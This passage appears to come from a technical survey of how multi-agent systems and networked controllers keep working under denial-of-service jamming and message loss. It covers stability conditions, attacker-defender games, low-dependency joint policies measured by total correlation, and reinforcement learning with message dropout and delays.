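Agents may also be able to pay for safe links. In *Nash Equilibrium Between Consumer Electronic Devices and DoS Attacker*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2025) study devices that send measurements to a remote estimator over separate channels. Each device can pay to make its channel immune, and the attacker pays for each channel it attacks. A packet is lost only if the attacker hits an unprotected channel. Suppose, for one channel, that a lost packet costs the device 10 and earns the attacker 10, protection costs 2 and an attack costs 3. At equilibrium the device protects its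 channel 70 percent of the time, the attacker attacks 20 percent of the time, and 6 percent of packets are lost. Constant protection would prevent all losses, but the attacker would then stop attacking and the device would be paying for protection it no longer needed. With many channels the equilibrium is hard to compute, so the paper uses reinforcement learning to search for it, when the two sides have the same information and when they don't.

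### Limits on frequency and duration

All these games require a model of what the jammer wants. De Persis and Tesi (2015), in *Input-to-State Stabilizing Control Under Denial-of-Service*, avoid this by limiting only how often and for how long the attacks occur. A denial-of-service attack, in their usage, is any interruption that stops messages from getting through. For every interval from $\tau$ to $t$, they assume

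$$n(\tau,t) \le \eta + \frac{t-\tau}{\tau_D}, \qquad |\Xi(\tau,t)| \le \kappa + \frac{t-\tau}{T}$$

where $n$ is the number of attacks that start in the interval and $|\Xi|$ is the total time they last. In the long run, an attack starts at most once every $\tau_D$ seconds on average, and attacks take up at most a fraction $1/T$ of the time. The constants $\eta$ and $\kappa$ allow temporary bursts. With $\kappa = 2$ seconds and $T = 5$, for example, no single attack can last longer than 2.5 seconds.

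The limits on attack frequency and on total attack time are both necessary. One endless attack satisfies any frequency limit, and a jammer that sends a very short pulse during each transmission blocks everything while being active for almost no time.

The machine holds its last command during an attack. De Persis and Tesi prove that it remains stable if

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\Delta_*}{\tau_D} \;<\; \frac{\omega_1}{\omega_1 + \omega_2}$$

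The left side is the share of time without up-to-date commands. It includes the attacks and the wait of up to $\Delta_*$ after each one until the next transmission attempt. On the right, $\omega_1$ is the rate at which a measure of the deviation shrinks while communication works, and $\omega_2$ bounds its growth rate otherwise. The condition ensures that the measure shrinks more than it grows.

This guarantee holds whatever the jammer knows, including the controller's design and transmission schedule. No link has to be safe, since an attack blocks both measurements and commands. The sender does need to notice the attack so it can retry faster and shorten the wait. In an earlier version, *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service* (De Persis and Tesi, 2013), the sender treats a missing acknowledgement as a lost packet and keeps trying until a packet gets through.

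The condition is conservative. For an unstable example system with a standard controller, it guarantees stability only if attacks take up at most about 3 percent of the time. A stronger controller raises this limit to about 10 percent. In a simulation with the stronger controller, the system stayed stable even though it was under attack about 42 percent of the time. De Persis and Tesi attribute the gap partly to their rough bound on growth during an attack and partly to the wide range of attacks they allow. However, the simulated attacks were random, so the result doesn't show that the system would stay stable against a jammer that chose the worst moments to attack.

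### Predicting and holding

A controller with a good model can tolerate far more. Feng and Tesi (2016), in *Resilient Control under Denial-of-Service*, keep a simulation of the machine running during an attack and reset it whenever a measurement arrives. Only the measurements cross the network, so commands are safe. If $\Delta$ is the time between transmissions, stability then requires only

$$\frac{1}{T} + \frac{\Delta}{\tau_D} < 1$$

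Feng and Tesi show that no controller can improve on this limit for the whole class of attacks, because some permitted attacks beyond it destroy stability.

Under this condition the deviation dies out if the disturbances and measurement noise do. While they persist, however, the guarantee is only that the deviation stays bounded, and the bound can be enormous. The longest possible gap between two measurements is

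$$\Delta + \frac{\kappa + \eta\,\Delta}{1 - 1/T - \Delta/\tau_D}$$

With $\Delta = 0.1$ seconds, $\kappa = 0.5$ seconds and $\eta = 1$, the gap is at most 1.3 seconds if the left side of the condition is 0.5, and 6.1 seconds if it is 0.9. If prediction errors can grow at a rate of 1.5 per second, as in the example system of De Persis and Tesi, a small measurement error could grow about sevenfold in the first case and more than 9,000-fold in the second, by which time a balancing robot would long since have fallen over.

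How much blocked communication a controller can tolerate depends mainly on what happens to the error during an attack. In *Resilient Extremum Seeking Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Denial-of-Service Attacks*, Teixeira, Coutinho and colleagues (2026) study a controller that searches for the best setting of an unknown system by varying the input slightly and measuring the effect. The system has no unstable motion of its own, so if both ends hold the last value they received, the average search error stays constant during an attack and resumes shrinking afterwards. The search therefore gets close to the best setting as long as the blocked fraction is below 1. If each successful step removes 10 percent of the error, a thousandfold reduction takes about 66 steps without attacks and about 330 if attacks block 80 percent of the steps.

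Holding the last command matters here because, if the system applied zero whenever a command went missing, an attack timed to match the small variations could move the point where the search settles. Making the variations smaller would increase this error. Applying zero was the better choice in the earlier example of an unstable machine, so the right fallback depends on the task. Teixeira and colleagues assume that acknowledgements reveal which transmissions failed.

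### Attacks on a shared network

When several agents share a network, one attack can silence all of them at once. *Towards Stabilization of Distributed Systems under Denial-of-Service* (Feng, Tesi and De Persis, 2017) applies the same limits on attack frequency and duration to a group of connected machines that transmit in turn, and calculates how much interruption the group can tolerate. Taking turns lengthens the wait after an attack. If ten machines share a channel and each transmission takes 10 milliseconds, a machine that has just missed its turn waits another 100 milliseconds. *Self-triggered coordination over a shared network under Denial-of-Service* (Senejohnny, Tesi and De Persis, 2015) uses similar limits for agents that try to agree on a common value and decide for themselves when to communicate next.

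Researchers have also designed algorithms that seek equilibria under these attacks. *Fast Distributed Algorithm for Aggregative Games in Malicious Environment* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites one that works in continuous time on directed networks. Chen, Cai and colleagues cite another in which each agent adjusts its gain using information about its neighbours.

In the tunnel game from the section on equilibrium seeking, the two robots play best responses to each other's last report. They stay where they are when a jammer blocks both links, and they still need about ten successful exchanges to reduce their error a thousandfold. If the jammer can block at most $\eta + \nu k$ of any $k$ consecutive rounds, the robots complete ten exchanges within about $(10+\eta)/(1-\nu)$ rounds. With $\eta = 5$ and $\nu = 0.9$, that is about 150 rounds, compared with 10 without jamming.

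This calculation assumes that the jammer blocks both links together. A jammer that can choose individual links may need much less total blocking time. If it permanently blocks only the link from robot 1 to robot 2, it uses half of the total link time and keeps robot 2 from ever learning where robot 1 has gone. Larger teams can be more vulnerable. Suppose six robots form two groups of three, with every pair in a group connected and a single connection between the groups. Permanently blocking that one connection takes up only a seventh of the total connection time but splits the team. A limit on total blocked time therefore guarantees little in a network. The limit has to apply to each link, or at least to each set of links whose loss would split the team.

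### Removing and restoring links

The agents can also fight back by raising their transmission power. *Dynamic Resilient Network Games with Applications to Multi-Agent Consensus* (Nugraha, Cetinkaya and colleagues, 2020) models this as a game between an attacker that removes links from a network and a defender that restores some of them. All links work in both directions. Each player has an energy supply that recharges over time, and both know the whole network and each other's resources. The defender notices every attack but can respond only after a fixed delay.

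The players compete over a connectivity score $\hat\lambda$. If the network is connected, the score is the smallest number of links whose removal would split it. If it is already split, the score is minus the number of links needed to reconnect it. An attacker that removes $m_A$ links for a time $\delta_A$, against a defender that restores $m_D$ of them for a time $\delta_D$, earns

$$U_A = -\hat\lambda(m_A, 0)\,(\delta_A - \delta_D) \;-\; \hat\lambda(m_A, m_D)\,\delta_D \;-\; \beta_A\, m_A\, \delta_A$$

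where $\beta_A$ is the cost of removing one link per unit of time. The defender earns the score itself, minus its own costs. To solve the game, Nugraha and colleagues first find the defender's best response to each attack and then the attack that does best against those responses. The attacker may stay idle, attack until its energy runs out, or stop just as the defender is about to respond.

One of their networks has four agents and five links. Removing two links can split it in two, and removing all five separates every agent, for a score of −3. The attacker gains most per link by removing all five, but this is worthwhile only if $\beta_A$ is below 3/5. Adding the one missing link lowers this limit to 1/2, because the attacker then has to remove six links for the same result. If all five links are down and restoring each one lowers the defender's payoff by 0.8 per unit of time, the defender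 does best by restoring three, the smallest number that reconnects everyone.

The model helps the defender a lot by assuming a safe channel to agents under attack, which the defender needs to tell particular agents to raise their power. Both players also consider only the current round, so the attacker may spend energy that would be more useful in a future round. Later work by the same group, including *A Rolling Horizon Game Considering Network Effect in Cluster Forming* (2023), has players look several rounds ahead and then plan again.

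The connectivity score can also be a poor guide to the damage. Suppose four agents in a ring try to agree on a value by averaging with their neighbours, starting, in order around the ring, at 0, 0, 10 and 10. If the attacker removes the two links between unequal neighbours, the pairs stay at 0 and 10 and never agree. If it removes the two links between equal neighbours, each remaining pair averages 0 and 10, and all four agents reach 5. Both attacks split the network into two pairs, so they get the same score. An attacker that can see the agents' values would choose the first attack, so a defender that protects links by connectivity alone may protect the wrong ones.

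### Positions that survive the worst blocked links

Robots can prepare for an attack by choosing where to stand. If an opponent can block any set $F$ of up to $k$ links, the team looks for the plan $\pi$ with the best worst case:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{|F| \le k}\; W(\pi, F)$$

Suppose two robots report what they see to a base, and welfare is the value of the reports that arrive. In a chain, the far robot's reports are worth 5 and pass through the near robot, whose own reports are worth 3. In a cluster, both robots stay close to the base, and each robot's reports are worth 3. Each robot can reach the base directly or through the other.

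| Blocked links, chosen by the opponent | Chain | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 6 |
| One | 0 | 6 |
| Two | 0 | 0 |

A team that fears one blocked link should choose the cluster, even though its welfare is a quarter lower than the chain's when no link fails. If links instead fail independently 5 percent of the time, the chain has higher average welfare, about 7.4 compared with 6.0. The cluster does better on average only if links fail more than about 20 percent of the time. Choosing the cluster is therefore too cautious for ordinary radio noise, but it would save the mission if someone blocked the chain's last link.

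The planning problem grows quickly. Six robots have 30 one-way links, and an opponent that blocks ten of them can choose from about 30 million sets for every plan the team considers.

### Setting the budget

The cluster's guarantee also disappears abruptly, because one blocked link does no harm but two can cut off both robots. A single jammer beside the base could block both of the base's links at once. An engineer who assumes that each link fails independently 5 percent of the time would expect this only once in 400 attempts. The engineer should therefore set the budget by counting possible causes of failure, such as jammers or walls, and including every link each could block.

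Budgets on time fail more gradually. Suppose a designer assumes no more than five packets in a row will go missing, on a link that sends ten packets per second and loses each independently with probability 0.1. Even without an attacker, six losses in a row will occur about once every 31 hours. In the model of De Persis and Tesi, one unusually long outage doesn't destroy stability, because a larger $\kappa$ can account for it and the stability condition doesn't depend on $\kappa$. But the guaranteed limit on the deviation gets much weaker. In their example with the standard controller, each extra second in $\kappa$ multiplies that limit by about 2,500. If attacks exceed the permitted long-run share of time, even this weaker guarantee no longer holds, although the simulation with 42 percent of the time blocked suggests the machine may still work.

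A larger budget makes such surprises rarer, but it worsens the agents' performance even when nobody attacks. By Ploeg and colleagues' figures, a vehicle platoon that always assumed a jammed radio would drive 34 metres apart at 100 km/h instead of 7. A platoon that drops back only when the radio fails avoids most of this loss, but a jammer that can see the road could strike just before the leading car has to brake.

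## Planning a joint policy that depends little on messages

A team that expects its links to fail can choose a plan that needs few messages, so that it loses little if a jammer or a wall blocks its radio signals. Karabag and colleagues explain how to compute such a plan, how agents can follow it without contact, and how much losing contact can lower their chance of success.

The setting is a cooperative Markov game. Each agent has its own local states, such as cells on a grid, and its own actions. Each action moves the agent to a new local state with known probabilities. The team succeeds if its joint state reaches a target set without first entering a forbidden set. A joint policy gives the probability of each joint action in each joint state. Each agent observes only its own state, so the team normally needs messages at every step.

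In the paper's main example, two robots have to cross a mountain range to reach their targets without coming too close to each other. They can go through either of two narrow valleys. The lower one is short, but the robots have to take turns in it. The upper one runs beside a lake, and if either robot slips into the water, the mission fails. Robots that can communicate do best by taking turns in the lower valley, while robots that can't may be safer in separate valleys.

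### Imaginary teammates

A law of motion alone can't predict a teammate's decisions, but every agent has a copy of the joint policy, which describes how the whole team decides. Imaginary play uses this copy. When messages stop, each agent repeats four steps:

1. It draws a new state for each teammate at random, using the teammate's last known or imagined state and action and the model of how that teammate moves.
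2. It combines these imagined states with its own true state and draws a joint action from the policy.
3. It carries out its own part of that joint action.
4. It keeps the other parts as its teammates' imagined actions for the next round.

When contact returns, the agents exchange their true states, discard the imagined ones and go back to drawing joint actions together.

Suppose the robots lose contact just before robot 2 enters the lower valley. Robot 1 simulates robot 2 moving through the valley and waits until the simulated robot has left. If the real robot 2 has slipped and fallen behind, robot 1 may enter too early.

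### Total correlation

How much harm such errors can do depends on how strongly the agents' behaviour is connected under the policy. Karabag and colleagues measure this with total correlation. Let $X^i$ be agent $i$'s whole path of states and actions when all messages arrive, and let $X$ be the joint path of the team. The entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable a path is. Total correlation is

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} H(X^i) - H(X)$$

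If the agents behave independently, the entropies of their paths add up to the entropy of the joint path, and $C$ is zero. If one agent's path gives information about another's, the joint entropy is less than that sum, and $C$ is positive.

Under the policy that chooses between the site-covering equilibria (Y,X) and (X,Z) by a coin toss, each robot's choice has an entropy of $\ln 2$. The joint choice has the same entropy because one toss decides both robots' choices, so $C = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. A policy that always chooses (Y,X) has $C = 0$ and needs no messages.

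The dependence created by the coin remains even when the robots share their states. According to *Decentralized Master-Mind* (2026), a paper on finding paths for many agents, the messages have to include the random choices themselves. The two robots could avoid this by storing the same list of random numbers before the mission, but robot 1 couldn't learn from the list that robot 2 had slipped.

Total correlation also equals the divergence between the team's behaviour with full communication and its behaviour with none. In imaginary play, robot 1 and its imaginary teammate together produce a complete run of the joint policy, with the same probabilities as a run with messages. Robot 1's own path is therefore exactly as likely as before, and the same is true of robot 2. But the robots make their random draws separately, so the probability of a joint path is now the product of the probabilities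 of the individual paths. If $\Gamma$ is the distribution of joint paths with full communication and $\Gamma_i$ is agent $i$'s part of it, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two behaviours is

$$\sum_{\xi} \Gamma(\xi)\,\log\frac{\Gamma(\xi)}{\prod_i \Gamma_i(\xi^i)} \;=\; \sum_i H(X^i) - H(X) \;=\; C$$

where $\xi$ runs over all joint paths.

This calculation depends on agents drawing their teammates' states at random rather than assuming the most likely ones. Each agent therefore acts on a single guess, though it might do better by weighing all the places a teammate could be. Karabag and colleagues respond that methods that choose the best next step by weighing these possibilities don't guarantee good results over a whole path. Computing the best policy for a team that never communicates is also NP-complete, even when the mission has a fixed length and the agents move independently.

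### How far success can fall

By a general result called the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probability of any event differs between two distributions by at most $\sqrt{1-e^{-D}}$, where $D$ is their divergence. Success is such an event. If the team succeeds with probability $v$ when all messages arrive, then without messages it succeeds with probability at least

$$v - \sqrt{1 - e^{-C}}$$

The same bound holds if the agents communicate for a while and then lose contact permanently. The time of the loss can depend on what the agents have done, as when two robots move to opposite sides of a mountain, so the bound covers a jammer that watches the team and permanently cuts all links at the worst moment.

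If communication instead fails independently at each step with probability $q$, the probability of success is at least

$$\max\Big( v - \sqrt{1-e^{-qC}},\;\; v\,(1-q)^{\ell/v} \Big)$$

where $\ell$ is the average number of steps the task takes with full communication. The second expression bounds the chance that the team succeeds before any failure occurs. For a task that takes ten steps and succeeds with probability 0.99, it guarantees at least 0.89 when 1 percent of exchanges fail, however dependent the agents are. For longer outages, the guarantee depends mainly on $C$:

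| Total correlation $C$ | Largest possible loss of success, no messages | Largest possible loss, 10% of exchanges fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

The guarantee is useful only when $C$ is small. With $C = 1$, a team that always succeeds with messages might succeed only a fifth of the time without them. But a high total correlation doesn't prove that a policy is fragile, because the actual loss can be much smaller than the bound. In the coin-toss example, the robots always reach an equilibrium with messages and do so half the time without them, a loss of 0.5, while the bound allows 0.71. If each robot were in its own tunnel and they used the same coin only to decide which way each should walk around a pillar, $C$ would still be 0.69, but losing messages would do no harm.

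The hidden agent's weak influence in the staircase game gave no such protection because it concerned payoffs, while total correlation describes how the agents behave.

### Finding a low-dependency policy

The designer wants a policy that succeeds often, finishes quickly and has a low total correlation. Karabag and colleagues maximize

$$v - c_1\,\ell - c_2\,\bar C$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are weights that the designer chooses. Shorter missions leave less time for messages to fail. This objective stands in for the bound itself, which is too complicated to optimize directly.

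$\bar C$ is an upper bound on the total correlation $C$, which is hard to compute exactly because one agent's path, viewed alone, can depend on its entire past through its teammates' hidden states. The method replaces each agent's path with a simpler process that takes each action in each state as often as the agent does, but without that memory. This process has at least as much entropy as the original path, so $\bar C \ge C$ and any guarantee computed from $\bar C$ is valid.

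The unknowns are the expected numbers of times that the team takes each joint action in each joint state. The terms $v$ and $\ell$ are linear in these unknowns, and the entropy of the joint path is concave, so an objective with only these terms would be easy to maximize. The full objective also subtracts the entropies of the individual agents, which adds a convex part, so it can have several local maxima.

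The convex-concave procedure solves this problem by replacing the convex part with a straight-line approximation at the current solution, solving the resulting easier problem, and repeating. The objective never decreases from one round to the next, but the procedure may stop at a local optimum. For the robots in the mountains, it could return a policy of taking turns in one valley even if using separate valleys scored higher. A designer can try several starting points, but this doesn't guarantee the best policy. The performance bound still applies to whatever policy the procedure returns.

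### Two robots and two valleys

In the experiment, the two robots move on a grid of 25 cells. At each step, a robot can stay put or try to move in one of four directions, and 5 percent of the time it slips into a neighbouring cell. The baseline policy maximizes the probability of success, assuming communication always works.

| Policy | Route | Success with messages | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
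| Baseline | Both robots use the lower valley | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Low-dependency | Robot 1 uses the upper valley, robot 2 the lower | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The low-dependency policy's success rate is two percentage points lower than the baseline's when communication works and 15 points higher when it doesn't. If communication either works perfectly or fails for the whole mission, the low-dependency policy is better once the chance of failure exceeds about 12 percent. Brief random losses are a weaker reason to choose it. Each successful exchange corrects the robots' imagined states, so the baseline's success rate began to fall significantly only when more than 40 percent of exchanges failed.

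The paper gives two different figures for the fall in total correlation. According to the abstract and introduction, the low-dependency policy has about one fifth of the baseline's total correlation, but according to the results section, its total correlation is three orders of magnitude lower than the baseline's. The difference doesn't affect the measured success rates, but it greatly changes the guarantee. If the baseline's total correlation were 1, for example, the guarantee would allow a loss of 0.43 under the first figure and 0.03 under the second.

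In a second experiment, three robots start in different corners of a grid, and each has to reach another corner without a collision. The low-dependency policy sends them all counterclockwise around the edge. Without messages, it succeeds 70 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for the baseline. The gain is larger than in the valleys, but the robots still fail 30 percent of the time, so a fixed direction of travel doesn't remove the need for messages here.

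### When messages are false

Chen, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Differential Privacy in Cooperative Multiagent Planning*, apply the same measure to agents that sometimes report false but plausible locations to keep their true paths private. The other agents treat every report as true. In the valley task, the false reports reduce the baseline's probability of success from 0.99 to 0.13, far below the 0.82 that Karabag and colleagues measured with no messages. The low-dependency policy still succeeds with probability 0.92.

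The comparison between false messages and silence is only approximate, because Chen and colleagues let each agent draw its own action even when reports are true. It still matches the earlier finding that a corrupted message can do more harm than a missing one. Chen and colleagues' agents can't fall back on imaginary play because, for privacy, they don't know how their teammates move.

Chen and colleagues also test four servers that need repairs. The team has to get all four running normally, with no more than two offline and no more than two under repair at any time. Both policies almost always succeed when reports are true. When reports are false, the low-dependency policy succeeds more than 87 percent of the time from every starting condition tested and consistently beats the baseline.

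The baseline takes 30 to 40 steps with true reports, while the low-dependency policy takes 3 to 6. The baseline is slower because its servers wait for particular joint states before they act. Part of the difference may also come from the penalty on long missions, which the baseline lacks. Neither paper tests that penalty separately, so the experiments don't show how much of the improvement is due to lower total correlation.

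Some tasks have no good policy that depends little on messages. If two robots must lift a beam at a moment that only one of them can recognize, they need a message. Chen and colleagues suggest that designers can treat a total correlation that stays high during optimization as a sign of such a task.

### What the guarantee requires

The proof assumes that each agent's movements depend only on its own state and action. If robot 2 can push robot 1 or block its path, robot 1's imaginary run no longer has the same probabilities as a real one, and the divergence no longer equals $C$. The robots in the valleys satisfy this assumption because a collision counts as a failure of the task and doesn't change how either robot moves.

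All agents must also switch to imaginary play at the same step. Karabag and colleagues assume that the agents check together whether communication is available, and that either every message gets through or none does. On a real radio link, robot 1 may receive robot 2's state while its own report is lost. Robot 1 then keeps drawing joint actions as if robot 2 were taking part, while robot 2 switches to imaginary play. Further messages can't guarantee that they agree on the mode, as the two generals problem shows. A policy with low dependence should make such a mismatch less harmful, but the theorems don't cover this case.

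The method is also hard to scale because the number of variables grows exponentially with the number of robots. Each robot can occupy any of 25 cells and take any of five actions, which gives 125 combinations, so two robots require 15,625 variables. Three robots on the same grid would require about 2 million, and four about 244 million. Karabag and colleagues propose simplifying the joint states and actions to handle larger problems, but leave this for future work.

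Total correlation also adds up all dependence among the agents, regardless of which of them need to communicate. *Synthesis of Communication Policies for Multi-Agent Systems Robust to Communication Restrictions* (2025) gives an example in which only two of three agents can share their precise locations without penalty. Minimizing total correlation produces a policy with a total correlation of 0.591, but it breaks the restriction because all three agents must coordinate at one step. The paper's method finds a policy that respects the restriction but has a higher total correlation, 0.693, so minimizing total correlation would not select it. Minimizing total correlation suits a team that may lose all contact, but a team that knows which links it will keep should plan for those links.

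### When a teammate breaks down

Imaginary play also assumes that the shared model is correct. If robot 2's motor fails during an outage, robot 1 keeps imagining robot 2 moving at normal speed. In *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams*, Bramblett, Gao and Bezzo (2023) handle this with a short list of possible behaviours for each robot, ordered by likelihood. In their simulations, a robot may travel at 2, 1 or 0.5 metres per second. Each robot tracks where its teammates would be in each case and where they would expect it to be.

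When the robots lose contact, they all assume the first possibility. Suppose robot 2 then slows to 1 metre per second. It follows the second path on its own list, but it knows that robot 1 still expects it on the first. Both robots can change plans without a message because both can calculate when their first paths should bring them within range of each other. If they don't make contact then, both move on to the second possibility and head for the meeting point it implies.

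Bramblett and colleagues simulated two robots with a radio range of 10 metres in 15 random areas, each 50 metres square. The robots covered the area faster than a pair that had to stay in range, with or without breakdowns, and their median time was close to that of a pair with unlimited range. The method also worked in laboratory tests with two wheeled robots, including a test in which one robot developed a fault while out of contact. But the designer has to list the possible faults in advance. A robot that stops completely wouldn't follow any of the three paths in the simulations.

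Changes in the surroundings can also make old plans unreliable. In *Multi-robot coordination for connectivity recovery after unpredictable environment changes* (2025), groups of robots that lose contact predict one another's behaviour from what they knew when they disconnected, and use these predictions to reconnect.

### Sparse dependence in dynamic games

Listing every joint state isn't possible when agents have continuous positions and speeds. *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria with Sparse Inter-Agent Dependencies* reduces dependence in such games by removing whole agents from one another's control rules. In a linear-quadratic game, the equilibrium controls at each step have the form $u = -Px - \alpha$, where $x$ is the full state. The matrix $P$ divides into blocks, and the block $P^i[j]$ determines how agent $j$'s state affects agent $i$'s control. The designer normally finds $P$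 by solving the linear equations $SP = Y$ at each step, working backwards from the end of the game. The sparse method instead solves

$$\min_{\hat P}\; \tfrac12\,\|S\hat P - Y\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i \ne j} \big\|\hat P^i[j]\big\|$$

The penalty $\lambda$ applies only to dependence on other agents. Because it is proportional to the size of a block rather than its square, it can reduce a weak dependence to exactly zero. In a scalar example with $S = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, an equilibrium value of 2 becomes 1.5 and a value of 0.3 becomes 0. When a block is zero, agent $i$ doesn't need agent $j$'s state at that step, so losing that link has no direct effect on agent $i$'s control.

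For given $S$ and $Y$, the resulting matrix differs from the equilibrium by at most the sum of the penalties divided by the square of the smallest singular value of $S$. The paper also proves that, under certain stability conditions, sufficiently small penalties keep the policy close to the equilibrium as the calculation works backwards through a long game. For games with nonlinear motion or non-quadratic costs, the method solves a series of linear-quadratic approximations, but the paper does not prove that they converge.

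In a simulation of four vehicles crossing paths, vehicles 1 and 2 stop using each other's states once they have passed each other, and both ignore vehicle 4 while it is far away. The links the vehicles need change during the manoeuvre, so a network can save capacity by carrying only the messages needed at each moment.

The 77 percent reduction in cost mentioned earlier comes from a test in which robot 1 follows a winding path and robots 2 and 3 try to keep formation around it. Each robot knows its own state exactly but receives noisy readings of the others. The sparse policies did better in about 82 percent of the comparisons, and at every nonzero noise level, some positive penalty beat the ordinary equilibrium. At one high noise level, the best penalty was $\lambda = 5$. With $\lambda = 15$, robots 2 and 3 ignored all the other robots, which was still better than reacting fully to the noisy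 readings.

The noise in this test was often extreme, with a standard deviation of up to 45 metres on a course 60 metres wide. The robots also used each reading on its own instead of combining it with earlier ones, so better estimation might have produced some of the same improvement. *Linear-Quadratic Gaussian Games with Distributed Sparse Estimation* (2026) studies games in which each agent estimates the joint state from its own sparse observations.

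Leaving out agents also saves computation. *A Player Selection Network for Scalable Game-Theoretic Prediction and Planning* (2025) trains a neural network that uses agents' past movements to choose which of them a robot should include in its game. This typically makes the game 50 to 75 percent smaller and performs nearly as well as the full game. Since computing time grows with the cube of a game's size even in simple cases, halving the game can cut the time to about an eighth.

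Total correlation gives a bound on the harm from lost messages, but these two methods for ignoring agents have no similar bound. If an agent loses a link it still depends on, it needs a substitute for the missing state, such as a prediction from an imaginary teammate.

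## Learned controllers and unreliable messages

Planning a joint policy requires a model of how each agent moves, and exact planning also requires a list of every joint state. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, agents instead learn by trial and error, usually in a simulator. Each agent's policy is a neural network that turns its inputs into an action, and training adjusts the network to increase the team's reward. This works for teams too complex for exact planning, but a network is reliable only on inputs that resemble its training data.

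Many methods use no messages after training. In centralized training with decentralized execution, a second network called the critic receives every agent's observations and scores the agents' choices, but it is used only during training. The policies receive only local observations, so a radio failure after training doesn't affect them. The drawback is that an agent can't use information it doesn't sense itself.

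*Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Santos, Carvalho and colleagues, 2022) measured this loss in performance in HearSee, a task where two agents have to reach a landmark. One agent knows the landmark's position but not its own, and the other knows both agents' positions but not the landmark's. With one standard learning algorithm, agents that used only their own observations averaged −114.5, while agents that shared observations over an unreliable link and estimated the missing ones averaged −29.6.

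### Inputs that never occurred in training

Other methods let agents exchange messages while they work, which may be raw observations or codes that the networks learn to produce. Agents often train on perfect channels, and *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (2026) finds that the methods it covers don't yet fully account for noisy or lost messages.

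When a message goes missing, the software still has to fill its place in the network's input, often with zeros. A network trained on perfect channels treats these zeros as a real message. Suppose the tunnel robots from the section on equilibrium seeking have learned to play best responses. They are at their equilibrium positions, 3 and 6 metres from the entrance, when robot 2 loses a report from robot 1. The zero that replaces it would normally mean that robot 1 is at the entrance, so robot 2 moves to 4.5 metres. Training also gave the policy no incentive to remember old reports, because a new one always arrived.

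Such a policy can do worse than one that never communicates. In another task from Santos and colleagues, two agents have to cover two landmarks, but one sees only horizontal positions and the other only vertical ones. Each message arrived with a probability that the researchers drew at random between 0 and 1. With QMIX, another standard learning algorithm, the average scores were:

| Method | Score (higher is better) |
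|---|---|
| No messages | −177.8 |
| Trained on perfect channels, zeros for missing messages | −201.2 |
| Trained with random message losses | −157.2 |
| Missing messages estimated from earlier ones | −145.7 |

### Losing messages on purpose

The third row of the table uses message dropout, which *Message-Dropout* (Kim, Cho and Sung, 2019) introduced partly to speed up learning in large teams. During training, the method zeroes out each teammate's whole message with a fixed probability but always keeps the agent's own observation. The network therefore learns to act on many combinations of messages.

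Kim and colleagues tested the method on a grid where pursuers have to surround two evaders. With half of the links broken, policies trained with dropout caught more evaders than policies trained on perfect channels or without communication. With every link broken, the dropout policies still beat those trained on perfect channels, but the policies trained without communication did best.

One likely reason is that dropout rarely produces complete silence. With five teammates and a dropout rate of 20 percent, an agent loses all five messages in only about one in 3,000 training examples. A higher rate makes silence more common, but it also gives the agents less chance to learn how to use messages.

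More recent experiments test dropout against losses that follow a different pattern. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025), the training losses are independent, while the test losses depend on the distance between agents or come from a channel that switches between good and bad conditions. The distance-based losses did the most damage. The table compares two tasks, one a chase and the other a contest in which a team has to mislead an opponent about its target:

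| Task and test channel | Trained on perfect channels | 20% dropout | 50% dropout | 80% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chase, perfect | 75.9 | 70.3 | 65.9 | 72.1 |
| Chase, heavy distance-based loss | 1.5 | 68.7 | 66.3 | 71.4 |
| Misleading, perfect | −6.7 | −6.8 | −6.6 | −6.7 |
| Misleading, heavy distance-based loss | −45.3 | −27.3 | −7.7 | −6.8 |

A dropout rate of 20 percent was enough for the chase but not for the second task. A high rate can also hurt performance. In a third task with perfect channels, the score was 38.0 with 80 percent dropout, compared with 54.4 with 20 percent.

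These figures are imprecise, and in the chase the standard deviations are often nearly as large as the averages. The scores for agents without communication also rise from 5.2 to 71.2 as the channel gets worse, which is odd because the channel shouldn't affect agents that receive no messages. The fall from 75.9 to 1.5 is large enough to take seriously, but the table is not reliable for comparing small differences between dropout rates.

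The paper's own method adds a reward when an agent's actions depend on messages that arrived intact, and a penalty when they depend on lost or damaged ones. This raised the chase score to 138.0 under heavy loss, but it also raised the score on a perfect channel from 70.3 to 134.7, so most of the gain doesn't come from resistance to loss. Training on the same loss pattern as in the test helped further. It improved the score under medium distance-based loss from −127.6 to −98.0 in a task where agents spread out over landmarks. Designers should therefore simulate the real channel during training if they can measure it, and use random dropout if they can't.

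Santos and colleagues added a flag for each missing observation so that agents could tell a missing message from a message full of zeros. With the two algorithms mentioned above, the flags made little difference to performance in any of six tasks.

### Waiting for messages and using old ones

When a message is late, an agent can wait for it or act without it. A car at a junction might learn of a hidden vehicle by waiting, but it then has less time to brake. *DACOM* (Yuan, Chung and colleagues, 2022) trains a separate neural network to choose the waiting time from the agent's observations and recent communication delays. The critic scores the action and the wait together, so the agents learn when a message is worth the lost time.

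The DACOM experiments used average message delays of 10 to 90 percent of the time between decisions. In a game where four predators chase faster prey, DACOM earned more reward than methods that ignore delay or stop waiting after a fixed time. Above about 70 percent, it did no better than agents without communication, and the paper also reports no advantage when delays are below 10 percent. The paper doesn't separately test trained agents on delays absent from training.

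DACOM assumes that messages arrive before the next decision. When they take several decisions to arrive, waiting is no longer practical, and an agent that trusts old messages can do worse than one that receives none. *CoDe* (Song, Lin and colleagues, 2025) therefore has agents include in each message a learned summary of their intended next actions, which stays useful for longer than a report of their current position. A remote controller that puts several planned commands into one packet relies on the same idea.

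The receiver gives more weight to teammates whose intentions are relevant to its own, and multiplies each weight by a discount for age:

$$\hat\alpha_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\gamma^{\Delta t}$$

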